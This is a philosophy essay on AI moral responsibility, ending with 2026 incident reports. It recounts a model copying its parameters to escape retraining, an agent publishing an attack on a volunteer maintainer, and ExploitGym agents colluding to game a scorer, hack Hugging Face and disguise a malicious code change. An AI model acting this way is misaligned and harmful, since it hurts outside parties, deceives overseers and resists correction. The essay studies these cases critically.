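| Weak | Recognising and acting on at least one sufficient reason | Passes easily |

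So on the moderate form, the agent that deleted the folder had the control that blame requires, provided the process was its own.

This verdict depends on the claim that a process which can act on one reason can act on any. Alfred Mele objected by describing a man so afraid of leaving home that he would do it only if the house were on fire. He could leave because of a fire, but it doesn't follow that he could have left for his daughter's wedding. The worry is greater for a language model. All four refusals might come from versions that mention courts or regulators, because post-training taught the model to be careful around legal wording. If so, one process may produce the refusals and another the deletions, and Fischer and Ravizza's test applies only to the process that produced the act. Researchers could check by removing legal words from the description of the court order and adding them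 to the description of the patient's scans.

They would also have to rule out chance, because a model's output varies from run to run. An agent that refused any version 40% of the time, whatever the reason in it, would refuse exactly four out of ten with probability

$$\binom{10}{4}(0.4)^4(0.6)^6 \approx 0.25.$$

The weak form is even easier to pass by luck. An agent that refused 5% of all tasks at random would refuse at least one of the ten about 40% of the time. So the researchers should run each version many times and compare the results with versions that contain no reason to refuse.

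### Free will as a capacity to choose

Some philosophers think existing systems already have an important part of what responsibility requires. Christian List's *Can AI systems have free will?* (2024) gives three conditions for free will. The system must be an intentional agent, which pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities to choose from. It must also have causal control, meaning that those states make the difference to what it does.

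There are two tests for causal control. If the clinic's agent deletes the folder because it has the goal of freeing up storage, then it would not have deleted the folder without that goal, and it would delete the folder in similar circumstances if it had that goal.

Unlike Fischer and Ravizza, List requires real alternatives, which seems to rule out a computer that follows fixed rules. He answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose we describe an email agent as wanting to tidy an inbox and believing that its owner is busy. Many exact states of the computer fit this description, and each leads to only one output. Some lead the agent to ask its owner and others lead it to delete emails, so both options are open at the level of beliefs and goals. A critic may object that they look open only because the description leaves things out. This objection threatens human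 free will as much as machine free will, because descriptions of people's beliefs and goals also leave out the state of their neurons.

To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether we explain its behaviour better by treating it as an agent that chooses. A thermostat fails this test because a mechanical explanation is simpler and works just as well. List treats a good explanation as evidence of a capacity, not as what the capacity consists in. He can therefore say that a model with free will would not lose it if researchers learned to explain its output circuit by circuit, just as people would still vote for reasons if neuroscience were complete.

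The philosopher Frank Martela applied these conditions to two agents built on language models, the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager and a fictional killer drone called Spitenik. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that both seem to meet all three. Voyager is the better evidence because a fictional drone can't show that any real drone meets the conditions.

Martela and List agree that this kind of free will is not enough for moral responsibility. List thinks animals can have such free will too, and that responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought. A fox, for example, can choose between two henhouses without deserving blame for its choice.

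In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) reaches a more negative conclusion using conditions from List and Philip Pettit's book on companies and other groups. List and Pettit held that an agent is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Dai argues that AI systems lack this control, so even a perfect simulator of an ethical person would not be accountable. This is plausible for a chatbot, which can judge that a patient needs treatment but can only write about it. But an agent with permission to delete or keep a folder has much more control over what happens to the folder.

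### Sekatskaya's five conditions

Sekatskaya, who argued that a system might choose to keep its inherited concern for people, sets a higher standard for free agency than List does. She thinks current models meet only part of it.

| Condition | What the system must do | Current models, in her view |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | Track and protect its own continued operation | Meet it to a certain degree |
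| Initiating action | Start activities by itself | Mostly don't, because developers build them to answer requests |
| Psychological continuity | Carry beliefs, intentions and dispositions forward in time | Have it within a conversation, but lack a lasting form |
| Weak reasons-responsiveness | Recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise, and act on it, in at least some cases | Arguably meet it |
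| Stable personality frame | Keep core preferences and higher-order goals as it changes | Leave this mainly to future systems |

Her evidence for self-preservation includes a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus learned that its developers would train it towards a conflicting goal. In one set-up, it tried to copy its parameters out of their reach in 35% to 80% of runs, compared with 0.5% when it had no information about the new training. The experimenters had given it the opportunity, so the figures don't show how often a model would try this in ordinary use.

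It is also unclear why blame should depend on self-preservation. A suicide bomber has given up on surviving and is still responsible for the deaths. Initiative seems unnecessary too, since a soldier who only acts on orders can be to blame for carrying out a massacre. List likewise thinks an agent that waits for prompts can choose freely while it works, and compares it to an animal that hibernates between periods of activity.

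On reasons-responsiveness, Sekatskaya points out that developers ask models to be helpful, honest and harmless at once. No fixed rule settles what a model should say about a friend's mediocre novel, so it has to track what the user wants and why. She asks why a system that can respond to other people's reasons could not respond to its own. Perhaps it could, but a good salesman also tracks what his customers want, and this doesn't make their interests matter to him. Her weak form of the condition is also the easiest for an agent to meet by chance.

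### Values that somebody else put there

Developers choose a model's training text, reward some of its answers and sometimes write its principles. If it then acts badly, one might think that all the blame belongs to them. Derk Pereboom's manipulation argument is the best-known attempt to show that responsibility can't survive this sort of history. It uses a series of cases about Professor Plum, who murders White for selfish reasons:

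1. If neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment, he isn't responsible, even though his reasoning responds to reasons much as another selfish person's would.
2. He is no more responsible if they programmed him once, at the beginning of his life, and then left him alone.
3. He is no more responsible if nobody programmed him, but his community trained him strictly in childhood to reason selfishly.
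4. He is no more responsible if ordinary causes beyond his control made him the man he is.

Therefore, nobody deserves blame for acts that result entirely from causes beyond their control.

A language model's history falls somewhere between the programming and the strict childhood. But if the argument succeeds, neither people nor machines are responsible. Anyone who wants to blame people but excuse machines has to find the point in the series where responsibility begins and show that trained models fall before it.

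Sekatskaya thinks that a change to an agent is compatible with its freedom if the change grows out of its existing character, but not if it overrides that character, as hypnosis or direct intervention in the brain does. This distinguishes the remote-controlled Plum from an ordinary man. Her distinction doesn't show that pretraining is manipulation, because a system has no character to override before pretraining. It counts more clearly against later retraining that the system has not agreed to. On this view, a developer who corrects a fault in a working agent may make the agent less responsible for what it does next, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to build responsible machines.

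Comparing training with upbringing also counts against excusing machines too quickly. List notes that judges can hold someone responsible for a crime even if he did not control the whole process that formed his character. A man whose parents taught him to steal is still responsible for a burglary he commits at thirty, although we may judge him less harshly. By then he has met honest people, seen what burglary does to its victims, and had years to reject what he learned. Developers usually deploy a model with fixed parameters soon after training, so it has no comparable period in which to reject what it learned.

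Fischer and Ravizza's ownership condition requires an agent to see itself as responsible and to base that view on evidence. A developer can easily train a model to write "I take full responsibility", but the model would write it because of the training, not because it had evidence that its choices affect people. An agent that worked for months, kept records of how its actions affected others, and changed how it worked as a result would have a better claim to own its decisions.

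The developers would be to blame in either case. Parents who train a child to steal are at fault for the thefts even if the child is also partly to blame.

### Knowing a norm without caring about it

In five versions, the clinic's agent wrote that there was a good reason to keep the folder and then deleted it. A person who did this might be weak-willed or might not care about the patients. Philosophers have argued for decades about people who seem not to care about anyone, such as psychopaths. Psychopathy is a personality disorder that involves a lack of empathy and remorse, but many psychopaths can say which acts other people condemn.

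It is uncertain how well psychopaths understand moral condemnation. Most children can tell a moral rule from a convention. They say that a teacher's permission would make it fine to talk in class, but not to hit someone. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic offenders treated both kinds of rule as moral, though they may have been trying to make a good impression. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues told offenders in advance how many of the listed acts were morally wrong, so that they gained nothing by condemning every act. Overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well the offenders sorted the acts.

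Neil Levy argues that psychopaths are not responsible, because they don't grasp how harming someone differs from breaking a convention. Matthew Talbert argues that they can deserve blame. A psychopath who hurts someone for fun judges that the victim's pain is no reason to stop, and the victim can fairly resent this contempt, whatever made the psychopath unable to judge otherwise. Gary Watson takes a middle position. In Shoemaker's terms, he thinks that psychopaths' cruelty is attributable to them but that they aren't accountable for it, because they can't understand the moral demand that blame expresses.

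If Levy is right, a system that reproduces moral language without grasping why harm matters is not to blame either. But Talbert's argument does not automatically extend to machines. The psychopath has aims of his own and ranks his victim's pain below them. When the agent deletes the scans, it may have judged that the patient matters less than the storage space, or the note about the patient may have had no effect on what the agent did next. There is something like contempt to resent only in the first case.

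A defender of machine responsibility could answer that whether an agent cares depends mostly on what it gives up. A system that regularly sacrificed its own success at a task to protect patients, even when no rater would ever find out, would care in a sense that matters for conduct. Zhou and Ackerman's models did not work harder for causes they preferred, but an agent that doesn't write better essays for a patient's benefit might still protect her records.

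### What would bear the blame

Suppose the clinic's agent is one of a thousand copies running at the same time from the same parameters. One copy deletes the folder and the others do nothing wrong. We could blame the parameters, but all the copies share them. We don't blame a man's identical twin for his crime, but the copies are more alike than twins because they share a whole training history as well as a design.

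The persona is another candidate for responsibility. It has the traits we would criticise, such as carelessness, and developers may recreate it in a later model with different parameters. But a persona does nothing until a model runs it, and the same "careful assistant" may not remember, when working for one user, what it did for another.

List holds that free will belongs to the whole choosing system and not to the computer, just as it belongs to a person and not to her brain. Following a 2026 paper by Beckmann and Butlin, Sekatskaya more narrowly takes the subject to be the running instance, because information and intentions pass from one step to the next within a conversation. This fits the deletion best, since only that instance had the clinic's note in its context window. However, the instance may have stopped before anyone complains. Yue could complain to an agent that was still running,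 but compaction had already removed part of what it would have had to answer for. Agents with long-lasting memories would be better targets for such complaints.

Even if we knew which thing to blame, a penalty might not affect it. In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue that a being can be accountable only if penalties reliably affect it. A civil servant fears losing her job or going to prison, and she can't switch the fear off. Developers can make a digital system respond to a penalty, but an operator or an intruder can just as easily stop it responding, or delete its memory of the penalty. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders had proposed that people could censure artificial agents by modifying, isolating or deleting them. Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly, which gets rid of a nuisance but doesn't hold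 the fly responsible.

Schmitz and Bryson are right that deletion is not a punishment for something that doesn't mind being deleted. But someone who can't be punished can still deserve blame. A man who poisons his business partner and then dies in his sleep is to blame, though no court can punish him. Schmitz and Bryson can answer that we hold anyone responsible in order to maintain or improve society, so there is no point in including beings that penalties can't influence. Someone who thinks blame is about what people deserve will find this answer incomplete, though it is a good argument against relying on machine responsibility in a government office.

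### Seeing and correcting one's own errors

Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, looks for a test of accountability that doesn't require knowing a system's beliefs or whether it is conscious. He argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is sufficiently committed to the relevant norms, and that following the norms is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. It can't be necessary, because people hold someone accountable for a violation only if she has broken a norm. It isn't sufficient, because a dog may obey the rule against taking food from the table only while disobedience has consequences. A dog's guilty look is also weak evidence of commitment, since dogs give it even when they have done nothing wrong, if they expect a scolding. A language model's apology could be weak evidence for a similar reason.

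According to Fleig-Goldstein, a system shows commitment to a norm through how it copes when following the norm gets harder or easier. He calls the relevant ability meta-reflection. A system's constraints are the facts about it that limit its performance, such as a small memory or a misleading instruction in its context window. The system is resource-rational if it performs as well as anything with those constraints could. It has a meta-reflective capacity towards a goal if it stays resource-rational when someone changes the constraints, which usually requires it to change its strategy.

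For example, GPT-3 might agree and apologise if a user told it that 3 + 3 is 7, while GPT-4 kept to the right answer. Fleig-Goldstein counts GPT-4's behaviour as a limited but genuine commitment to rational norms. In contrast, some image generators drew an elephant when asked for a room without one, apologised, and drew another elephant. Their failure to correct the mistake after several complaints is much stronger evidence that they lack such a commitment than the first mistake alone.

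Commitments can also differ in strength. If $B(a)$ is the set of constraints under which system $a$ fails to keep to a norm as well as it could, then $a$ is more committed than $b$ when

$$B(a) \subsetneq B(b),$$

that is, when $a$ breaks down only in circumstances where $b$ does too, and $b$ breaks down in others besides. A vegan who would eat meat only if she were starving is more committed than one who would eat it when starving or to be polite. But a vegan who gives in only to hunger and one who gives in only to politeness can't be ranked. The same goes for an email agent that forgets its instructions in a very large inbox and another that ignores them when the owner sounds impatient.

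Whether a failure deserves blame depends on the constraint that caused it. Fleig-Goldstein describes three drivers who miss a change in the speed limit. The first was avoiding a car that overtook him dangerously, so he has an excuse. The second was upset about work, so she deserves a ticket but can keep her licence. The third was drunk, and then does the same thing twice more, which shows he isn't competent to drive. Roughly, a constraint excuses an agent if the agent couldn't reasonably have improved on it, and it undermines competence if the agent can't improve enough even after repeated failures.

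The loss of Yue's instruction fits this scheme quite well. Forgetting under compaction might be excusable if the agent could not have prevented it. If it could have saved the rule to a note before the context window filled, the failure looks more like the upset driver's. And if it kept losing such rules after users had complained, it would not be competent to manage an inbox. Researchers could test this by gradually shrinking the window and checking whether the agent starts to save its instructions or ask for them again.

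Fleig-Goldstein accepts that on his account even a very smart toaster could be committed, if it fetched or ordered bread whenever it ran out. He doesn't mind this, because the toaster's commitment would be far too weak and narrow for responsibility. A more serious problem is that we can't tell from persistence why someone persists. A woman with a severe meat allergy may refuse meat when she is hungry, offered money or under social pressure, and find clever ways around every obstacle, without thinking that eating animals is wrong. He could call her avoidance of meat a subgoal of staying healthy, just as he calls a deceiver's recycling a subgoal of looking virtuous. But then we need to know the goal behind the behaviour before we can call the commitment moral, and his test was supposed to work without guessing at goals.

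He also denies that anyone can be both competent and beyond redemption. A person who does something vile and shows no care for others may be unable to reform, and on his account society may confine her for protection but not because she deserves it. He therefore agrees with Levy about psychopaths, and many people will find this view too lenient towards those who know exactly what they are doing.

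### Whether only humans should answer

If artificial agents can't be responsible for the harm they cause, perhaps nobody is. In 2004, Andreas Matthias called this a responsibility gap, where a learning system causes harm and it seems unfair to blame any person for it. He argued that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it, and that nobody can fully do so once the machine has learned from experience.

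However, lack of control is not always an excuse. Someone who lets a dangerous dog off its lead in a playground is to blame if it bites a child, because she knew she couldn't control it. Schmitz and Bryson make a related point about government offices, where they think responsibility gaps result from design decisions. An official can often check a system's output without understanding how the system works. For example, if software highlights the points on which two documents disagree, she can read the documents to see whether the software is right. An institution that gives her no time or means to check has chosen to leave the gap open. Schmitz and Bryson use the term "ethics sink" for a gap that people hide by treating the software as a moral agent.

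Their remedy of keeping responsibility with humans carries a danger that they recognise. An organisation can put a person in charge of a system she can't control and then blame her when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". The remedy is therefore fair only if the people held responsible have real power over the system.

Joanna Bryson, who wrote that paper with Chris Schmitz, explains the idea behind it in her lecture *The Limits of Artificial Agency*. She describes responsibility as something that the moral agents of a society assign to one another as peers to uphold that society, and she says robots are not peers. Fleig-Goldstein asks what a system can do, while Bryson asks whether people could hold it to account within a working society. A future agent might notice and correct its errors reliably enough to meet his standard and still fail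 hers, because its owner could edit it overnight or run a million more copies of it.

Fleig-Goldstein and Bryson would both leave people in charge of today's systems. Fleig-Goldstein thinks that wherever a system can't correct itself, humans must notice and step in. The two disagree about whether better machines could change this, but Bryson's own treatment of companies suggests that they might. A table in the lecture lists many corporations, along with most humans, as unique, vulnerable and able to understand and carry out the law. If a company can have obligations, an agent doesn't have to be human to have them. List uses the same comparison with companies to argue that artificial agents can have free will.

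A defender of Bryson's view could reply that companies are made of people, who can go to prison or lose their savings, so a penalty on a company eventually reaches someone who minds it. An artificial agent with lasting memory, property it could lose and parameters that no one could secretly alter would come closer to having something of its own at stake. Schmitz and Bryson doubt that even this would make it a suitable member of a government office, because officials keep one another in check partly by having roughly equal power and similar motives. Whether anyone should build such an agent is a separate moral question. Bryson has argued since 2010 that we are obliged to build AI to which we owe nothing.

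## Incident reports: what AI agents did in 2026 and who answered for it

By February 2026, anyone could install OpenClaw, describe a personality in a text file and let the resulting agent act freely on the internet. One such agent, called MJ Rathbun, submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, rejected the code. The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him by name.

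### The attack on a volunteer

Shambaugh had ordinary reasons for rejecting the contribution. Matplotlib requires a human to take part in new contributions because reviewing code takes volunteers' time, and he had written up this task so that beginners could learn from it. The agent accused him of prejudice for the rejection (Willison, 2026), and 404 Media quotes its complaint that he had decided "AI agents aren't welcome contributors".

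The post appealed to a norm many people accept, that we should judge work by its quality and not by who did it. It was persuasive, and Shambaugh estimates in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side. But someone who understands this norm also knows when a distinction is fair, and keeping a beginners' exercise for beginners is hardly prejudice. The agent also got obvious facts wrong.

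The agent's personality file, its "soul" document, contained one "real rule", which began "Don't be an asshole." The agent broke that rule on any ordinary reading. But the file also described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. Shambaugh finds the file remarkable mainly because it is so tame. People usually have to trick a model into behaving badly, and he saw no sign that anyone had done so here.

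The persona selection model can explain this, because in human writing a self-declared genius who never backs down is quite likely to write a rant after being turned away. But such a character might also have sworn and moved on to the next bug, and it is easy to find a persona that fits once we know what the agent did.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously within days. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called this a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. In the statement Shambaugh reproduces, the operator admits to supervising the agent with messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand. Afterwards, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally and kept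 it running for another six days.

Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%. It was active for 59 hours without a break and produced long posts faster than a person could have researched them. He gives a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, since the operator is anonymous and outsiders have no logs beyond the agent's public activity. He gives a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. Even if the agent acted without direction, the operator may have written the combative lines in its personality file, or the agent may have added them itself, because OpenClaw lets an agent edit its own personality.

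Shambaugh thinks these distinctions make little difference to the public, because harassment now takes little effort and is hard to trace either way. They matter a great deal for judging whether agents act on norms, because an attack that the operator dictated is mainly evidence of the operator's values and of a model's willingness to help.

The agent later apologised but left the attack online. In Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, a bioethicist argues that an agent can simulate regret but cannot repair damage or truly apologise. This agent ran the blog, so it presumably could have repaired some of the damage by taking the post down. We would also doubt a person's remorse if they apologised for an insulting post but left it up.

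Summer Yue immediately and publicly took the blame for her agent's deletions. Nobody took responsibility for the attack on Shambaugh under their own name. The operator gave an apology that Shambaugh calls half-hearted, and the agent's account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for it to be shut down.

The outcome was different when the technology site Ars Technica covered the affair using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. The site withdrew the article and admitted the fabrication. Readers knew whom to complain to, and the site had a reputation to lose.

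### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what the agents had done, and published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

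The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well agents can exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. Within hours they could produce the right answer to any task, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. About 700 agents then joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

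Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' recorded reasoning that the agents realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. The agents joined because they thought the group's research into cheating would be broadly useful, and because they were inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% took part, though some may have done so only briefly.

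An agent that recognises an act as unethical and does it anyway has learned the norm, at least well enough to apply the word, but hasn't followed it. Researchers comparing what models say with what they do usually have to use two separate tests, but here the judgement and the act came from the same run.

Other norms did seem to govern the agents' behaviour. They developed conventions for claiming ownership of work, asking others to hold off, and vetoing plans. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk to get information for the rest. "Recruiters" sought out agents with little budget left. One such agent already thought it was disqualified. A recruiter told it that it had nothing to lose and that its sacrifice would save hundreds, and asked it to honour its commitment.

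Joining the attack is poor evidence that the agents were loyal to one another. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the investigation, gives learning how the scorer worked as the most common reason for joining, and an agent that wanted to pass its own task had that reason even if it cared nothing for the others. The risky experiments are better evidence, because an agent that ran one could fail its own task for the benefit of the rest. But the recruiters deliberately chose agents that already had little chance of passing, and nobody knows how many agents with a good chance would have volunteered.

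The behaviour is recognisably human in one way. People have often been devoted to their comrades and ruthless to outsiders, and a thief may divide the loot fairly. A defender of the inheritance argument could therefore say that the agents inherited this pattern of conduct from us, but most people's ideals condemn it when the comrades are robbing somebody.

The agents were also selective about whom they deceived. They worked hard to make their cheating look legitimate, but the reasoning that investigators saw was about fooling the automatic scorer, not people. Greenblatt reports that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most severe cases, an agent made a malicious code change and gave it a misleading description. Perhaps the agents did not consider misleading a scorer to be lying, just as some drivers who would never lie to a police officer will cover their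 number plate from a speed camera. But people rely on the score, so fooling the scorer misleads them too.

### Objections and refusals

At least one agent stayed out, apparently on moral grounds. In Wijk and colleagues' paraphrase, it concluded that another agent was probably behind the uploads to Hugging Face, called this malicious activity, and decided to avoid it. Another agent vetoed a plan to gain access by deceiving people, but it had already found the credentials and devised the first successful attack, which is well past the point where most people would have stopped.

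Nearly all of the agents' activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5%. If the first agent, which refused, ran on the same parameters as hundreds that joined, it acted differently because of the text in its context or by chance. Its refusal would not show that it had a more honest character than the others.

Suppose that all 533 of the established agents ran on one model, and that this model would refuse once in 500 such situations. The probability of at least one refusal would be

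$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{500}\right)^{533} \approx 0.66.$$

So a single refusal is about what we would expect from a model that almost never refuses. The same reasoning applies to the agents that joined. If 700 people each decide to take part in a burglary, we learn something from each decision, but 700 copies of one model, reading one another's messages, give us much less evidence than their number suggests. The refusal is evidence that the model could recognise a reason to stay out and act on it at least once, which is the kind of evidence that accounts of reasons-responsiveness require, but it is hard to infer an agent's character from one run.

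### What an incident can reveal about values

These cases have an advantage over questionnaires because the agents were acting in the world and other people bore the consequences. At Hugging Face, investigators could also read what the agents wrote to themselves. That single well-documented case refutes the general claims that capable models never cheat together on a large scale and that a model will avoid an act it calls unethical. It is less of a problem for agarriga's argument that models are not clever enough to hide their scheming in their written reasoning, since these agents made little attempt to hide it there. They were also trying to pass a test, not to take over the world.

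It is much harder to learn from an incident why an agent acted as it did. An agent might join the attack because its peers asked, because it was trying to pass, or because the whole exercise was about hacking and one more target seemed normal. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to restart the agent from the same point and change one thing, for example by removing the peers' messages. Wijk and colleagues could not query the model responsible for most of the activity because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.

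The terms of the investigation also left out the questions most relevant to values: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Almost all of the data came from a single week. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and allowed the investigators to quote at most thirty extracts from the agents' reasoning, though the investigators say they stand by their conclusions.

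The investigators had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they used AI agents for much of the reading, but found them unreliable. One assistant summarised the malicious code change without making clear that it was deceptive. A second, asked to check the summary, suggested that it might overstate the problem, partly because the group of agents had approved the change. A human auditor who excused a fraud because the participants had agreed to it would soon be dismissed. The assistants' leniency may reflect what these models have learned, but it also means that some of the evidence about the agents' conduct was read by models with a similar outlook.

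Incidents are also a biased sample, because an agent that declines to break a rule rarely makes the news. The Decoder describes METR's proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, asking what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. This would help explain why agents misbehave, but to estimate how often they keep to their norms, companies would also have to record when an agent had a similar opportunity to misbehave and didn't.

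### Who answered for OpenAI's agents

OpenAI answered for the break-in, in the sense that it published a report and let outsiders examine what had happened. Platformer points out that the law did not require OpenAI to make so much public. In a separate incident, an OpenAI agent opened non-public Medicare files in Australia, and a company officer answered for it at a parliamentary hearing.

An officer at such a hearing can give the company's reasons for running the agent, describe the precautions the company took, and commit it to doing better. If the agent had its own reasons for opening the files, the officer can only report what its logs contain. Similarly, a parent whose child has broken a window can explain why she left him alone with a cricket ball, and can offer to pay, without being able to say what he was thinking. The hearing therefore holds people answerable for running the agent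 and leaves open whether the agent could be answerable for anything itself.

### Six criteria for responsible autonomy

The neuroscientist Paul Verschure, of Miguel Hernández University of Elche, has proposed a test for whether a system's choices are its own in two papers in *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society B*. The Brighter Side of News summarises them in *Free will is not an illusion*. One paper opens with Noor Inayat Khan, a wireless operator in occupied Paris. In 1943, after the Germans broke up her network, she had a chance to leave but stayed and kept transmitting. They captured and later executed her. Verschure thinks that a choice like hers draws on six capacities, which he calls Responsible Autonomy. The table applies them to someone who finds a wallet on the way to work.

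| Capacity | What it involves | The finder of the wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Active decoupling | Considering events beyond the immediate scene | Pictures the owner discovering the loss |
| Endogenous drive | Acting from needs and priorities of one's own | Wants to get to work on time |
| Leeway | Having several courses of action really available | Could look for a name, hand the wallet in or leave it |
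| Normative self-governance | Bringing a rule or value into the decision | Respects other people's property |
| Diachronic integrity | Keeping to commitments over time | Has long meant to be an honest person |
| Experiential ownership | Sensing that one started and controlled the action | Regards handing it in as her own act |

Each capacity comes in degrees, and a person in a hurry may use less of some of them. Verschure also offers a model of how the brain produces these capacities, with layers that range from bodily needs and quick reactions to thoughts about what other people believe. According to RBC-Ukraine, the model has five levels of control and builds on a theory that researchers have tested in more than 370 studies, including some on stroke rehabilitation. Those studies are a reason to take the theory seriously as an account of human brains, but they do not test what it implies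 about machines.

Verschure proposes testing AI systems with the Evaluation Suite for Responsible Autonomy. A tester looks for a mechanism that seems to produce a decision, then alters it and checks whether the decision changes as predicted. Suppose an email agent always waits for approval before deleting anything. It might weigh the owner's wishes against the benefits of a tidy inbox, or a separate filter might block the delete command. Both mechanisms produce the same behaviour, but if the tester weakens the agent's representation of the owner's wishes, only an agent that weighs those wishes should start deleting emails without approval. Testers who lack the access to do this have to record the capacity being tested as undetermined.

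Most of this experimental work has not been done yet, but Verschure concludes that no current AI system has responsible autonomy. RBC-Ukraine reports that he applied the method to two AI safety incidents from 2026 and found that the systems failed at least three of the six criteria. Their goals and rules of conduct came from outside the systems, and people could change or override them.

Those facts about the systems are not in much doubt, but they may not settle the matter. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave the agents the goal of passing a test, and nobody gave them the goal of breaking into another company. Verschure could answer that the break-in was only a means to the goal OpenAI supplied. But an employee who commits fraud to reach a sales target is also pursuing a goal her employer set, and we still blame her. The difference is that she has other goals of her own and can give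 up the target for their sake. An agent that refuses on moral grounds to join an attack might be doing something similar, but only a test of the kind Verschure describes could show whether it was.

His opening example also sets a high standard for the agents that sacrificed themselves for the group. They stuck to a shared project and gave something up for it, which resembles diachronic integrity. But they gave up a test score, often one they already considered lost, whereas Khan gave up her life for a commitment she had chosen and could have abandoned.

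### Liability without a guilty machine

Courts can decide who pays without settling any of this. Daniel Gervais and John Nay, in a paper for Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, call an AI agent a "phantom" because its actions affect people's legal rights although it has no legal standing. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they separate status (whether something is a legal person), attribution (how courts assign intent and responsibility) and governance (liability, regulation and insurance). Attribution does not depend on status. Courts already infer intent from conduct, and they attribute employees' knowledge to companies, which have no minds.

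Gervais and Nay propose five factors for deciding when to treat what an agent did as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They are not yet a recognised legal test. Applied to the two best-documented incidents, they come out roughly like this:

| Factor | Attack on Shambaugh | Break-in at Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative: how far the system went beyond its directions | The operator asked for bug fixes and apparently got an attack on a reviewer | OpenAI set tasks for isolated agents, which combined to attack another company |
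| Goal persistence: whether it pushed on past obstacles | It answered a rejection with public pressure, but later apologised | The agents worked at it for days |
| Inducement of reliance: whether its design invited trust | Little sign of this | Little sign of this |
| Opacity: whether anyone can reconstruct what it did | Outsiders have the personality file but few logs | Investigators had the agents' reasoning, but too much for people to read |
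| Deployment context: how risky or sensitive the setting was | A public project run by volunteers | A test of hacking ability |

Gervais and Nay describe the AI as "the means of attribution, not its target." A court that found the agent's conduct intentional would attribute it to a person or an organisation. But the further an agent departs from its directions, the more initiative it shows, so a court might more readily call its conduct intentional even though it is less likely that any human intended the harm. A court could avoid this difficulty by asking whether the operator took reasonable care. In the case of MJ Rathbun, the most relevant facts would then be the five-word messages and the six days of inaction.

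Some legislators and courts have moved in the same direction. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) made an airline responsible for its chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about the death of a 14-year-old who had used a chatbot, a federal court in Florida let several claims about the product's design proceed without deciding whether the chatbot was conscious or a legal person. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, stops anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault.

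Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, draw on how medieval English law treated dogs and their wild relatives. Their scheme, described in Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can answer for them.

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
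| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and changed |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients | Wolf: agents that earn money and create more agents |

AI agents can be compared to animals. The owner of an agent that is like a Pomeranian or a pit bull pays for the harm it does, and the pit bulls need closer regulation. People tolerate the agents that are like foxes. The Harvard group wants governments to keep the wolves away from anything dangerous, and Weinstock would have such agents carry digital "dog tags" that identify their owner and permissions.

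The magazine offers the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario. That seems wrong by the scheme's own criteria, because everybody knows whose agents broke in. They were more like a pit bull that had jumped its owner's fence. Shambaugh's attacker was closer to a stray, since nobody could find its owner, and a way to identify that owner would have helped Shambaugh more than any theory of machine responsibility. But an identifiable owner doesn't guarantee that anyone answers for what a system does. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched in 2024, told employers that they could take a share of workers' tips, and no court ever ruled on the advice.

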